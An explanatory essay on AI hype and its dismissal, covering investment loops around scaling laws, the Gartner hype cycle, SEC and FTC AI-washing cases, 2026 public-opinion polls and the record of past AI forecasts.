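1. Researchers make a promise. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power. People took them to mean that much larger models would be much more useful.
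2. Other people commit money and careers. Investors pay for chips and data centers, and engineers change jobs.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. A company that has raised billions for a better model has to produce one, so its managers set targets and deadlines. Rivals feel they can't afford to wait.
4. People compare the results with the targets. A good model lets the company promise more and raise more. After a poor one, it has to lower the promise, explain the delay or lose support.

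If a model is good, that is partly because people believed in it before it existed. A claim that goes beyond the evidence at the time can come true because enough people act on it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) writes the same loop in symbols:

F → I → C → P, and expected P → F

Investors pay for infrastructure that allows AI to become more capable, which is supposed to raise productivity. The productivity they expect next year determines how much they spend now. If they keep expecting much more than they get, debts and high valuations accumulate.

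In this chain, the link from computing power to performance is more reliable than the link from performance to revenue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and this has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. But these scaling laws predict technical scores, and customers may not pay for the improvement. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the laws predicted. Investors who believe in AI can fund a better model without creating a profitable business, much as earlier investors funded Britain's railways.

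Belief also has limits, since no amount of Navy money would have made the 1958 perceptron conscious. Researchers who study promises often pick technologies that succeeded, which makes promises look more powerful than they are. A fair test would compare two equally good technologies, one with much grander promises than the other, but such pairs are rare. The loop may also run in reverse, with investors abandoning a workable technology because someone has called it overhyped, but there has been less research on this.

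A promise can also draw money away from other work. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* argues that organisations that only built larger models received "vast amounts of funding", and that companies working on existential risk also raised a lot, while groups dealing with the harms of current systems got relatively little.

### Does hype follow a curve?

Many business people know a different account of expectations, the Gartner hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the advisory firm Gartner, introduced it in 1995. Her curve shows expectations for a new technology rising sharply to a "peak of inflated expectations", dropping into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing slowly to a "plateau of productivity".

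In *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, Fenn says she originally meant the chart as an "adopter beware type of message". It warned companies against buying too early, though she also thought waiting too long could ruin them. The chart later became a product that Gartner's clients looked forward to each year and began using to time their investments. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) were already calling the charts "a scorecard to separate hype from reality".

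In van Lente's cycle a promise can fail at any stage, whereas every technology on Gartner's curve eventually becomes useful. The technology blogger David Gerard objects that the curve doesn't come from empirical studies and doesn't account for technologies that fail to follow it. He says promoters of failed technologies like the curve because it presents success as inevitable.

The tests so far mostly support him. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts for emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then roughly followed the curve. More than 50 appeared in only one year. His review tests Gartner's analysts as much as the technologies, since a technology can leave the chart without failing. In 2013 Van Lente and two colleagues compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy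 and high-temperature superconductors, and found that it took a different course in each case.

In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. On that estimate, a product that its maker says is "just in the trough" has about a 40 percent chance of recovering. This figure is only a rough guide, because it depends on which technologies the researchers include and how they measure disappointment.

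### Selling AI that isn't there

AI washing usually involves claims about what a product does today, such as that an app works without human help. If such a claim is false when the seller makes it, later investment can't change that, whereas a promise about next year's model may come true with enough money.

The most famous statistic about overstating AI comes from *The State of AI 2019*, written by David Kelnar, head of research at the London investment firm MMC Ventures. Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI* reports that MMC examined 2,830 supposed AI start-ups and found that AI was an important part of the business at only 1,580, leaving 44 percent where it was not.

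The AI label had often come from websites that classify companies, The Quint notes, and it isn't clear how many of the companies were misleading their customers. Even so, people often repeat the finding as if 40 percent of them had lied. Kelnar told Forbes that most of the companies would have known how others were classifying them. Some probably saw little reason to correct a flattering mistake.

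Regulators' cases are better evidence of deliberate AI washing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first two in March 2024. The SEC (2024) found that the investment adviser Delphia had falsely claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". It also found that another adviser, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms paid $400,000 between them without admitting or denying the findings.

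Later cases led to criminal charges. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the case of Kubient, an advertising company that told investors its AI prevented about 300 percent more fraud than rival products. The SEC said the company had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Users tapped once to buy something, and AI was supposed to fill in the sizes, addresses and payment details on the retailer's website. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he raised more than $40 million partly on this claim, while the true automation rate was "effectively zero". Prosecutors say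 hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The law firm Quinn Emanuel adds that he allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly.

These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, his case was the first about AI disclosures to head for trial. Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so prosecutors allege that its AI never worked reliably, which is slightly different from alleging that it had none.

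The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, started a sweep called Operation AI Comply in September 2024. Its targets included a tool for writing fake reviews, an "AI Lawyer" service and companies that said AI would help people make money from online shops. FTC chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The effort continued after she left, and Fleischaker (2026), in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 associated with AI washing. Many of the most recent cases concern claims made to other businesses, which suggests that professional buyers need protection too.

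Fleischaker also lists common faults the advertising industry's own watchdog has found. Companies advertise features they haven't released, show demonstrations the product can't reliably match, or support productivity claims with users' impressions. Those impressions are especially weak evidence because people will credit even an imaginary AI with helping them.

Some of the 2026 cases have less to do with the technology, because this kind of fraud can work without any AI as long as investors have heard of it. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concerns a start-up that planned a marketplace for AI products and raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers. The SEC alleged that the waiting list didn't exist and that the company's valuations were the founder's own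 estimates. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) describes fake AI stock-trading schemes that cost hundreds of small investors more than $15 million.

Penalties are often small compared with the money at stake. GenesisAI's founder agreed to pay about $109,000, roughly 2 percent of what the company had raised, without admitting the allegations. The FTC settled with Air AI, a seller of customer service software, over its claims about business growth and earnings. The judgment was $18 million, according to AI Law Wiki, but the operators have to pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more. Prison is a stronger deterrent, though few people have faced it.

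The number of agency cases can't show whether AI washing is becoming more common, because it also depends on how hard the agencies look. The number of private lawsuits can't show this either. *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026) reports that investors' class actions rose 30 percent in the first half of the year, but a lawsuit is only an accusation, and investors tend to sue when share prices fall.

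### Do investors pay more for the word?

MMC also reported that start-ups labelled as AI companies attracted 15 to 50 percent more money in a funding round than other technology start-ups. The label may not be the cause, although people usually cite this figure to show that it is. Real AI companies may raise more because they need expensive chips and staff, or because they are better businesses. To measure the label's effect, a researcher would have to show investors the same business plans with and without the word "AI".

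Stronger evidence comes from the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74 percentage points more than expected from the market's movements. The gain was similar regardless of how much business a company did online.

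Cooper, Rau and three other researchers found that shares in companies that dropped ".com" from their names after the dot-com crash gained about 64 percent over sixty days. Investors rewarded whichever name was in fashion. AI researchers responded to similar incentives when they relabelled their work after the expert-systems boom. But the dot-com results come from an unusual market, and they don't show how much "AI" in a company's name is worth today.

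AI washing may also harm honest companies. When he announced the charges against Saniger, acting US attorney Matthew Podolsky said that such deception takes money from legitimate start-ups and "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". His claim is plausible, but he offered no measurements to support it.

### Can criticism spread a sales pitch?

The 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, by Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, describes another way that exaggerated claims spread, which he calls "criti-hype". A company announces that its technology will transform some part of life. Critics accept the claim but warn of harms where the company promised benefits. Readers then hear from both sides that the technology is extremely powerful, though nobody has checked whether it is.

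One of Vinsel's main examples is the belief that social media companies can control people's behaviour with targeted advertising. The companies make a similar claim to advertisers, and he thinks the evidence for it is poor. He also worries that critics who write about imaginary technologies neglect duller problems with the technologies people already use.

A recent FTC case fits his argument. Cox Media Group and two other defendants offered advertisers an AI service that they said used voice data from people's devices to target advertisements. Many people already suspected that their phones were listening to them, and the offer appeared to confirm it. The FTC alleged that the claims were false, so anyone who had denounced the service for eavesdropping had helped to advertise an ability it allegedly lacked. Record of Record puts the settlement at $930,000, and the proposed orders described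 by DLA Piper (2026) forbid the defendants to misrepresent how they collect and use voice data.

Criti-hype is a mistake only when the seller's claim is wrong. A critic who worried in 2021 about the forecast that chatbots would hold real conversations was right to take it seriously. Vinsel in effect advises critics to check what a technology does before writing about its effects. A critic who does that may still conclude that the technology is powerful and harmful.

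### Do laboratories advertise by warning?

Critics also accuse AI companies of warning about their own products to make them seem powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

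Later warnings were about larger dangers. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, treats talk of an apocalypse as one of the themes that made ChatGPT a sensation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* examines companies' essays about artificial general intelligence, using the idea of a "vanguard" that claims the authority to decide which futures are possible and which to avoid. A company in that position can present itself as both the source of the danger and the best protection from it. Critics suspected a commercial motive when Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, because large companies can afford licences more easily than small ones.

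It isn't clear that warnings help sales. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, articles about catastrophic risk made readers less positive about AI's effect on society, whereas advertisements usually try to make people more positive about a product. Investors might react differently. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media, but that attention may not lead to sales.

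A company's warning may be true even if the company profits from it. Burglar alarm companies profit from warning about burglaries, for example, and burglaries do happen. Judging a company's warning requires testing the system, or letting outsiders test it, and checking whether the company takes precautions that cost it money.

Many people who warn about AI also have nothing to sell. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control, when there were no AI companies to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. These people could be mistaken, and AI risk researchers do compete for grants and attention.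 But advertising can't explain why someone would give up money to warn people about AI.

### Who gains from playing AI down?

People have studied the motives for hype much more than the motives for dismissal, so the evidence here is mostly individual cases.

A writer whose subscribers pay for reasons to doubt AI might lose some of them by praising a new model, and a writer with an audience of enthusiasts takes a similar risk by criticising one. The success of the "95 percent of pilots fail" story shows that people want reasons to dismiss AI, but not that writers shade their opinions to satisfy them. Sellers can also gain when other people's products are dismissed, as the report behind that story promoted its publisher's own project.

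Professions have a more direct interest in understating AI. If clients believe that software can't do legal work, they keep hiring lawyers. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, the founder of DoNotPay, planned to have AI coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. He dropped the plan and said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The officials may have been protecting lawyers' business and still been right to object. DoNotPay was the "AI Lawyer" company in the FTC's 2024 sweep, and the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

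To test whether professionals underrate AI because it threatens them, researchers could have them grade work without telling them whether a person or a machine did it, then see whether grades for the machine's work fall once they are told. Lower grades might still reflect pride or habit more than fear of losing income.

Companies sometimes understate what their software does to avoid rules. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. An employer can decide for itself that its software plays too small a part to count, so it can avoid the audit by understating that part. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had done this and how many used no such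 tools.

A company may describe the same product differently to different audiences. While Tesla was selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" to drivers, its lawyers were telling California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the system only assisted the driver, which kept the system outside the state's rules for testing autonomous cars. The modest description was accurate, so it wasn't dismissal in the strict sense, but Tesla had little reason to emphasize it to buyers.

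Fear of liability can lead companies to overstate AI as well as understate it. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Exaggerating the chatbot's independence would have saved the company money, but the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

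Regulators have mostly punished exaggeration, while a columnist who wrongly says AI can't do something risks little more than embarrassment. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC is now looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. That could include companies that say too little, though none of the SEC cases described here punished a company for understating what its AI could do.

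## What does the public believe about AI in 2026?

In polls, few Americans say that AI is overhyped. Most expect it to matter a great deal, and more expect it to cause harm than did a year ago.

### Do people think AI is hype?

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, asked people to think about everything they had heard and read about AI. They could say it had been made "a bigger deal than it really is", made a smaller deal than it is, or "described about right".

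In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), 21 percent of all 5,023 adults surveyed chose "bigger", 36 percent chose "smaller" and 36 percent chose "about right". Pew didn't ask most of the rest because they had heard nothing about AI.

Rob Wiblin told Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, in an 80,000 Hours interview that he had expected the opposite result because he assumed people would discount an industry's praise for its own products. Yam was a little surprised too, since she sees about 17 headlines on AI a day and feels saturated. She takes the answers as a sign that people think there is something real behind the talk.

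The question doesn't specify who has been describing AI, or whether the "deal" is good or bad. Someone who thinks the news plays down either the dangers of AI or the cures for diseases would choose "smaller". The survey also can't show whether the events of August 2025 changed anyone's mind, because it took place two months before the disappointment over GPT-5 and the story about 95 percent of AI pilots failing.

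A 2026 poll suggests that few people feel let down by AI's progress. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 38 percent said about as fast. Only 8 percent said "not as fast", the answer you would expect from people who had believed big promises and been disappointed.

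People are more doubtful about investment in AI. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 54 percent said companies were investing too much in it. Some may expect a crash, while others may want companies to build less AI. A person can believe that AI is both a bad investment and a technology that will change the world, as Britain's railways were.

Many people also doubt that AI is reliable. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76 percent said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task included in both its 2023 and 2026 surveys. But the share who think so has fallen since 2023 by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. More people now say AI does these jobs about as well as a person.

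Over the past year, the share of respondents to Gallup's survey who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent. People seem to be slowly accepting that AI works, but they don't seem to like it any better.

### Powerful and unwelcome

Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype should expect little from it, whether good or bad. Few people answer that way. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57 percent rated AI's risks for society as high or very high and 25 percent rated its benefits that way. Since 15 percent gave both ratings, the share who expected at least one large effect was:

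57 + 25 − 15 = 67 percent

Of these, 42 percent saw high risks but not high benefits, and only 10 percent saw high benefits but not high risks. Many of the remaining third answered "medium" or "not sure". Just 6 percent of all adults called the risks low.

Pew's next survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found similar views. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16 percent expected a positive one. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly.

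The figure had hardly changed by autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) presents a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll*).

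People who answered "too fast" may fear powerful machines, or they may be tired of unfinished chatbots in their apps. The other answers suggest that fear is a large part of the reason. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

Quinnipiac University polled people again in September, after public warnings about AI agents acting on their own. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Offered four policies for AI companies, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. People who want a pause probably believe that the technology works.

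In March, Quinnipiac asked people whose reading of a medical scan they would want if an AI tool were proven to be more accurate than a human. The question separates whether people want AI from whether they think it is capable. Only 3 percent chose the AI alone, 14 percent chose the human alone and 81 percent wanted both. Using both could give a worse result than using the AI alone if a doctor overrules the more accurate tool.

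In 2025, Pew similarly asked people to imagine a good experience and then learning that AI was behind it. Forty-nine percent said that learning AI had made a painting they really liked would make them like it less, and 41 percent said they would feel worse about an experience with a helpful customer service agent if the agent turned out to be a chatbot. But respondents were only guessing how they would react, and buyers in the experimental game market didn't pay less for a game when they knew AI had designed it.

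People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country's jobs than on their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. These views could both be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs. The workers' answers may also reflect wishful thinking.

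Polls about feelings alone are harder to interpret. In a spring poll of 1,099 adult citizens, YouGov (2026) asked people to pick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". Someone who chose "skeptical" might doubt the technology, the companies or the chances of a good outcome.

### How can two polls disagree so much?

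Gallup found that 9 percent of Americans think AI does more good than harm, while Quinnipiac found in March that 34 percent think it will do more good than harm. The table shows these percentages alongside those from Pew's two questions about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

| Poll and subject | More harm, or negative | Equal | More good, or positive | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, day-to-day life | 55 | not an option | 34 | 11 |
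| Gallup, society in general | 39 | 52 | 9 | none reported |
| Pew, society | 40 | 31 | 16 | 13 |
| Pew, "you, personally" | 31 | 27 | 23 | 19 |

Gallup let people say that AI does equal harm and good, and about half of them did. Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick a side or decline to answer. If both polls had reached people with identical views, then of the 52 in every 100 who chose "equal", 16 would have moved to "more harm" without that option, 25 to "more good" and 11 to no opinion. That would account for the whole gap between the polls and mean that people in the middle lean slightly towards AI.

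The missing middle option probably isn't the only cause. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life. Pew asked the same Americans about AI's effect on themselves and on society, and found them less negative about the effect on themselves. That could explain some of Quinnipiac's extra "good" answers but not its extra "harm" answers, whereas the missing middle option explains both.

Comparing one organisation's results over time is safer than comparing results from two organisations. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac's "more harm" share rose from 44 to 55 percent. Gallup's rose by 8 points over roughly the same period, so both found that opinion got worse, though their results differ on how bad it is. Quinnipiac's September figure was 53 percent, and the two-point difference from March is too small to mean much.

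### Is it like this everywhere?

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across these countries, 59 percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The share who said such products made them nervous also rose, to 52 percent.

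In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 percent of respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and people were more excited than nervous. They share the American belief that AI is a big deal but not the American dislike of it, so the belief doesn't have to lead to dislike.

Singaporeans and Americans feel quite differently about AI, even though both call it "artificial intelligence". English is the main language of Singapore's schools and government. The difference is especially hard to explain if the name is to blame for public attitudes.

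Trust in government is one possible reason. In the same survey, 81 percent of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share of any country, while only 31 percent of Americans did, the lowest. Expectations about jobs also differ. About 67 percent of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60 percent of people in India, Mexico, Japan and several other countries expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates. But people in Japan trust their government on AI almost as little as Americans do, and countries differ in many other ways that could matter.

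Online surveys can also overstate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries, because their samples can include too many young, well-educated city dwellers. Stanford HAI gives this warning about a different survey, in which more than 80 percent of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement in a survey, which would increase the share who say that AI has benefits and the share who say that it makes them nervous.

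### The public and the experts

The gap between Americans and AI experts is as wide as the gaps between countries. An earlier report by Pew Research Center (2025) compared the two groups using 2024 surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts. The experts all lived in the US, worked on something related to AI, and had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years in five of the ten areas Pew asked about.

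| Area | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44 | 84 |
| How people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| The economy | 21 | 69 |
| The news people get | 10 | 18 |
| Elections | 9 | 11 |

Experts know more about AI than the public does, but that doesn't make them neutral. Most of them earn a living from it. Wiblin pointed out that people who expected AI to do harm might not have entered the field, and Yam added that they might not have stayed. Knowing how a model works is also of limited help in predicting how it will affect wages or schools. Experts and the public both have little confidence in the government or the industry to regulate AI effectively.

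Experts and the public also disagree about how often people use AI. Nearly 80 percent of experts thought that people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of adults said they did. Yam notes that many people use AI without realising it. In 2022 Pew described six common uses, including spam detection and fitness trackers, and only about three in ten Americans recognised all six as AI. If spam filters count as AI, the experts' estimate may be more accurate than the public's.

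Americans say that AI is moving too fast, but they expect it to improve more slowly than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public for 68 forecasts about AI. Stanford HAI reports that on questions about AI's abilities, the two groups' forecasts matched only 9 percent of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71 percent of cases.

These answers are compatible, because "too fast" compares AI's speed with what people want, and a forecast makes no such comparison. They also clarify Pew's question about hype. People who said that AI was a bigger deal than its coverage suggested were judging the coverage they had read, and probably few of them had read the experts' forecasts.

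One quotable figure from these forecasts looks like a mistake. According to the highlights of Stanford HAI's chapter, experts expect generative AI to assist with 80 percent of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10 percent. But the chapter's text gives the experts' median forecast as 18 percent, and elsewhere puts the gap between the groups at 8.2 points, which fits 18 percent but not 80.

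In one case, the public expected more of AI than the experts did, giving a higher probability that it would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. But the public predicted lower AI scores than the experts did on a test of difficult mathematics, so it probably wasn't more confident about AI's mathematical ability in general.

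Not all researchers believe the grander claims either. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Of those who answered a question about public perceptions, 79 percent said the perception of AI's abilities didn't match reality.

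### Did films teach people to fear AI?

When Pew asked people in 2025 to explain in their own words why they thought AI was risky, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam thinks such films prepared people to distrust AI, and that nothing equivalent happened with other inventions. She couldn't remember any feature film that portrayed smartphones as sinister.

Science fiction films have influenced what the public believes about AI, but less than discussion of them suggests. When Pew asked people in February 2026 what type of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Among people who rated AI's risks as high in 2025, 9 percent gave a reason that Pew classed as "AI taking over", while 27 percent worried about the loss of human skills and connections. One of them, a schoolteacher, feared that children would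 never feel "the struggle of what real learning is".

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents harming humanity on their own.

Timing is another problem for this explanation. Pew has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It jumped to 52 percent by August 2023 and stayed close to that for the next two years. By then the film *2001* was 55 years old and the name "artificial intelligence" was 68, so neither can explain a jump in a single year. Chatbots and the news about them are much more likely causes. The films may still have shaped what people feared once chatbots gave them a reason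 to be afraid.

### Does using AI make people like it?

Most people who use chatbots think the tools help them. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 61 percent of users said that chatbots made them more productive, and 9 percent said less productive. Users answered similarly when asked how informed chatbots made them feel. Half of adults now use chatbots, and the share using ChatGPT has risen from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent.

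If good experiences with AI improved people's overall view of it, the heaviest users should be the most hopeful, but that is true of only some groups. Seventy percent of Asian Americans use chatbots, and they were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help them personally than to harm them. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, more than in any other age group, but they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, at 48 percent. Men and women use chatbots at almost the same rate, but twice as many men as women expect AI to be good for society.

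People can easily like using AI and still worry about its effect on society. A student might be glad of its help with an essay but dread competing for jobs with software that writes essays.

Pollsters have linked familiarity with AI to both higher and lower expectations of job losses. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81 percent of the youngest generation expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any age group. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said young people were the most familiar with AI and the least optimistic about work. Two months later, CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults and found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. CBS suggested that younger people's greater familiarity with AI might be the reason.

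The two polls may differ because Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", which could make young people think of their own search for work. Chance may also have contributed, since each age group in a poll of this size has only a few hundred people.

### Do people who know more worry more?

Quinnipiac also asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose the strongest answers about concern and excitement in March.

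| How much they say they know | Very concerned | Very excited | Not excited at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50 | 12 | 36 |
| A good amount | 39 | 7 | 24 |
| Just some | 35 | 4 | 28 |
| Hardly anything | 31 | 3 | 54 |

Strong concern and strong excitement about AI both seem to rise with how much people say they know about it. Only about one adult in seven said they knew a great deal, so the figures for that group could easily be off by several percentage points.

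Pew's survey from the month before had milder results. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent expected it to be bad for society and 20 percent expected it to be good. Among those who had heard a little, 41 percent expected it to be bad and 13 percent expected it to be good, and more were unsure. In this survey, people who had heard more about AI were more likely to have an opinion about it, but not more likely to have a negative one.

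Both polls rely on people's own accounts of what they know, and people may feel well informed about AI but be wrong about how it works. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured knowledge with questions that had right answers and found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it.

People who knew less about AI were keener to use it even though they tended to rate it as less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did. The researchers think a machine that writes a poem or tells a joke seems magical to someone who doesn't know how it works, and that this awe makes them want to use it. For tasks that don't seem especially human, such as analysing test results, people who knew more were keener.

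The study and the polls measured different things, though both seem to show that knowledge puts people off AI. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person can be very concerned about AI and still use it every day. Tully and her colleagues studied willingness to use it, which depended on the task. Pew's 2025 results fit the part of their pattern that reversed, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85 percent thought that AI should play at least a small part in developing new medicines, compared with 52 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. A degree is only a rough stand-in for knowledge of AI, since many people have advanced degrees in unrelated subjects.

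In the same survey, 73 percent said it was extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is. If Tully and her colleagues are right, better-informed people will be more willing to let AI look for patterns in their blood tests but less eager to let it write their wedding speeches. Companies that support AI education to win customers may therefore be disappointed.

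## Which has been the better guide so far, the hype or the dismissal?

In a March 2026 poll, about half of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Since 2024, it has mostly developed faster than forecasters expected too. Before that, the famous forecasting mistakes were mostly too optimistic, and some of the machines that researchers promised for the 1970s and 1980s still don't exist.

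### What makes a fair score?

Nobody can score a prediction such as "AI will replace lawyers" unless it includes a date and a result that people can measure.

It helps if the forecaster also gives a probability. A common way to score these forecasts is the Brier score:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 percent about everything always scores 0.25. Overconfidence worsens the scores of enthusiasts and sceptics in the same way.

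The choice of predictions matters as much as the scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. But loud predictions are probably bolder than most, and all five were predictions of progress. A list of the most confident dismissals of AI could easily have as poor a record.

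A fairer method is to score forecasts on every question in a set that people chose before knowing the answers. Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder, did this with 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. It also describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. So forecasters may have begun to expect too little progress only recently.

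The well-known cases below are a biased sample too. They show how people go wrong, but not how often.

### Machines that could do any work

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Machines still could not do this in 1985, when the most admired AI programs were following hand-written rules to plan computer orders.

Simon and Allen Newell had already made narrower forecasts in 1957. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about forty years. A program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Late in life Simon said he had been a little far-sighted about chess, because the early machines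 were much too slow.

Marvin Minsky's best-known forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. It quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, and he may have been right. But he had written in a 1967 book that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, and that forecast was wrong too.

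A funder who relied on any of these dates would have wasted a lot of money, but Simon's prediction was a good guide to whether a machine could ever win at chess.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent by May 2025, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

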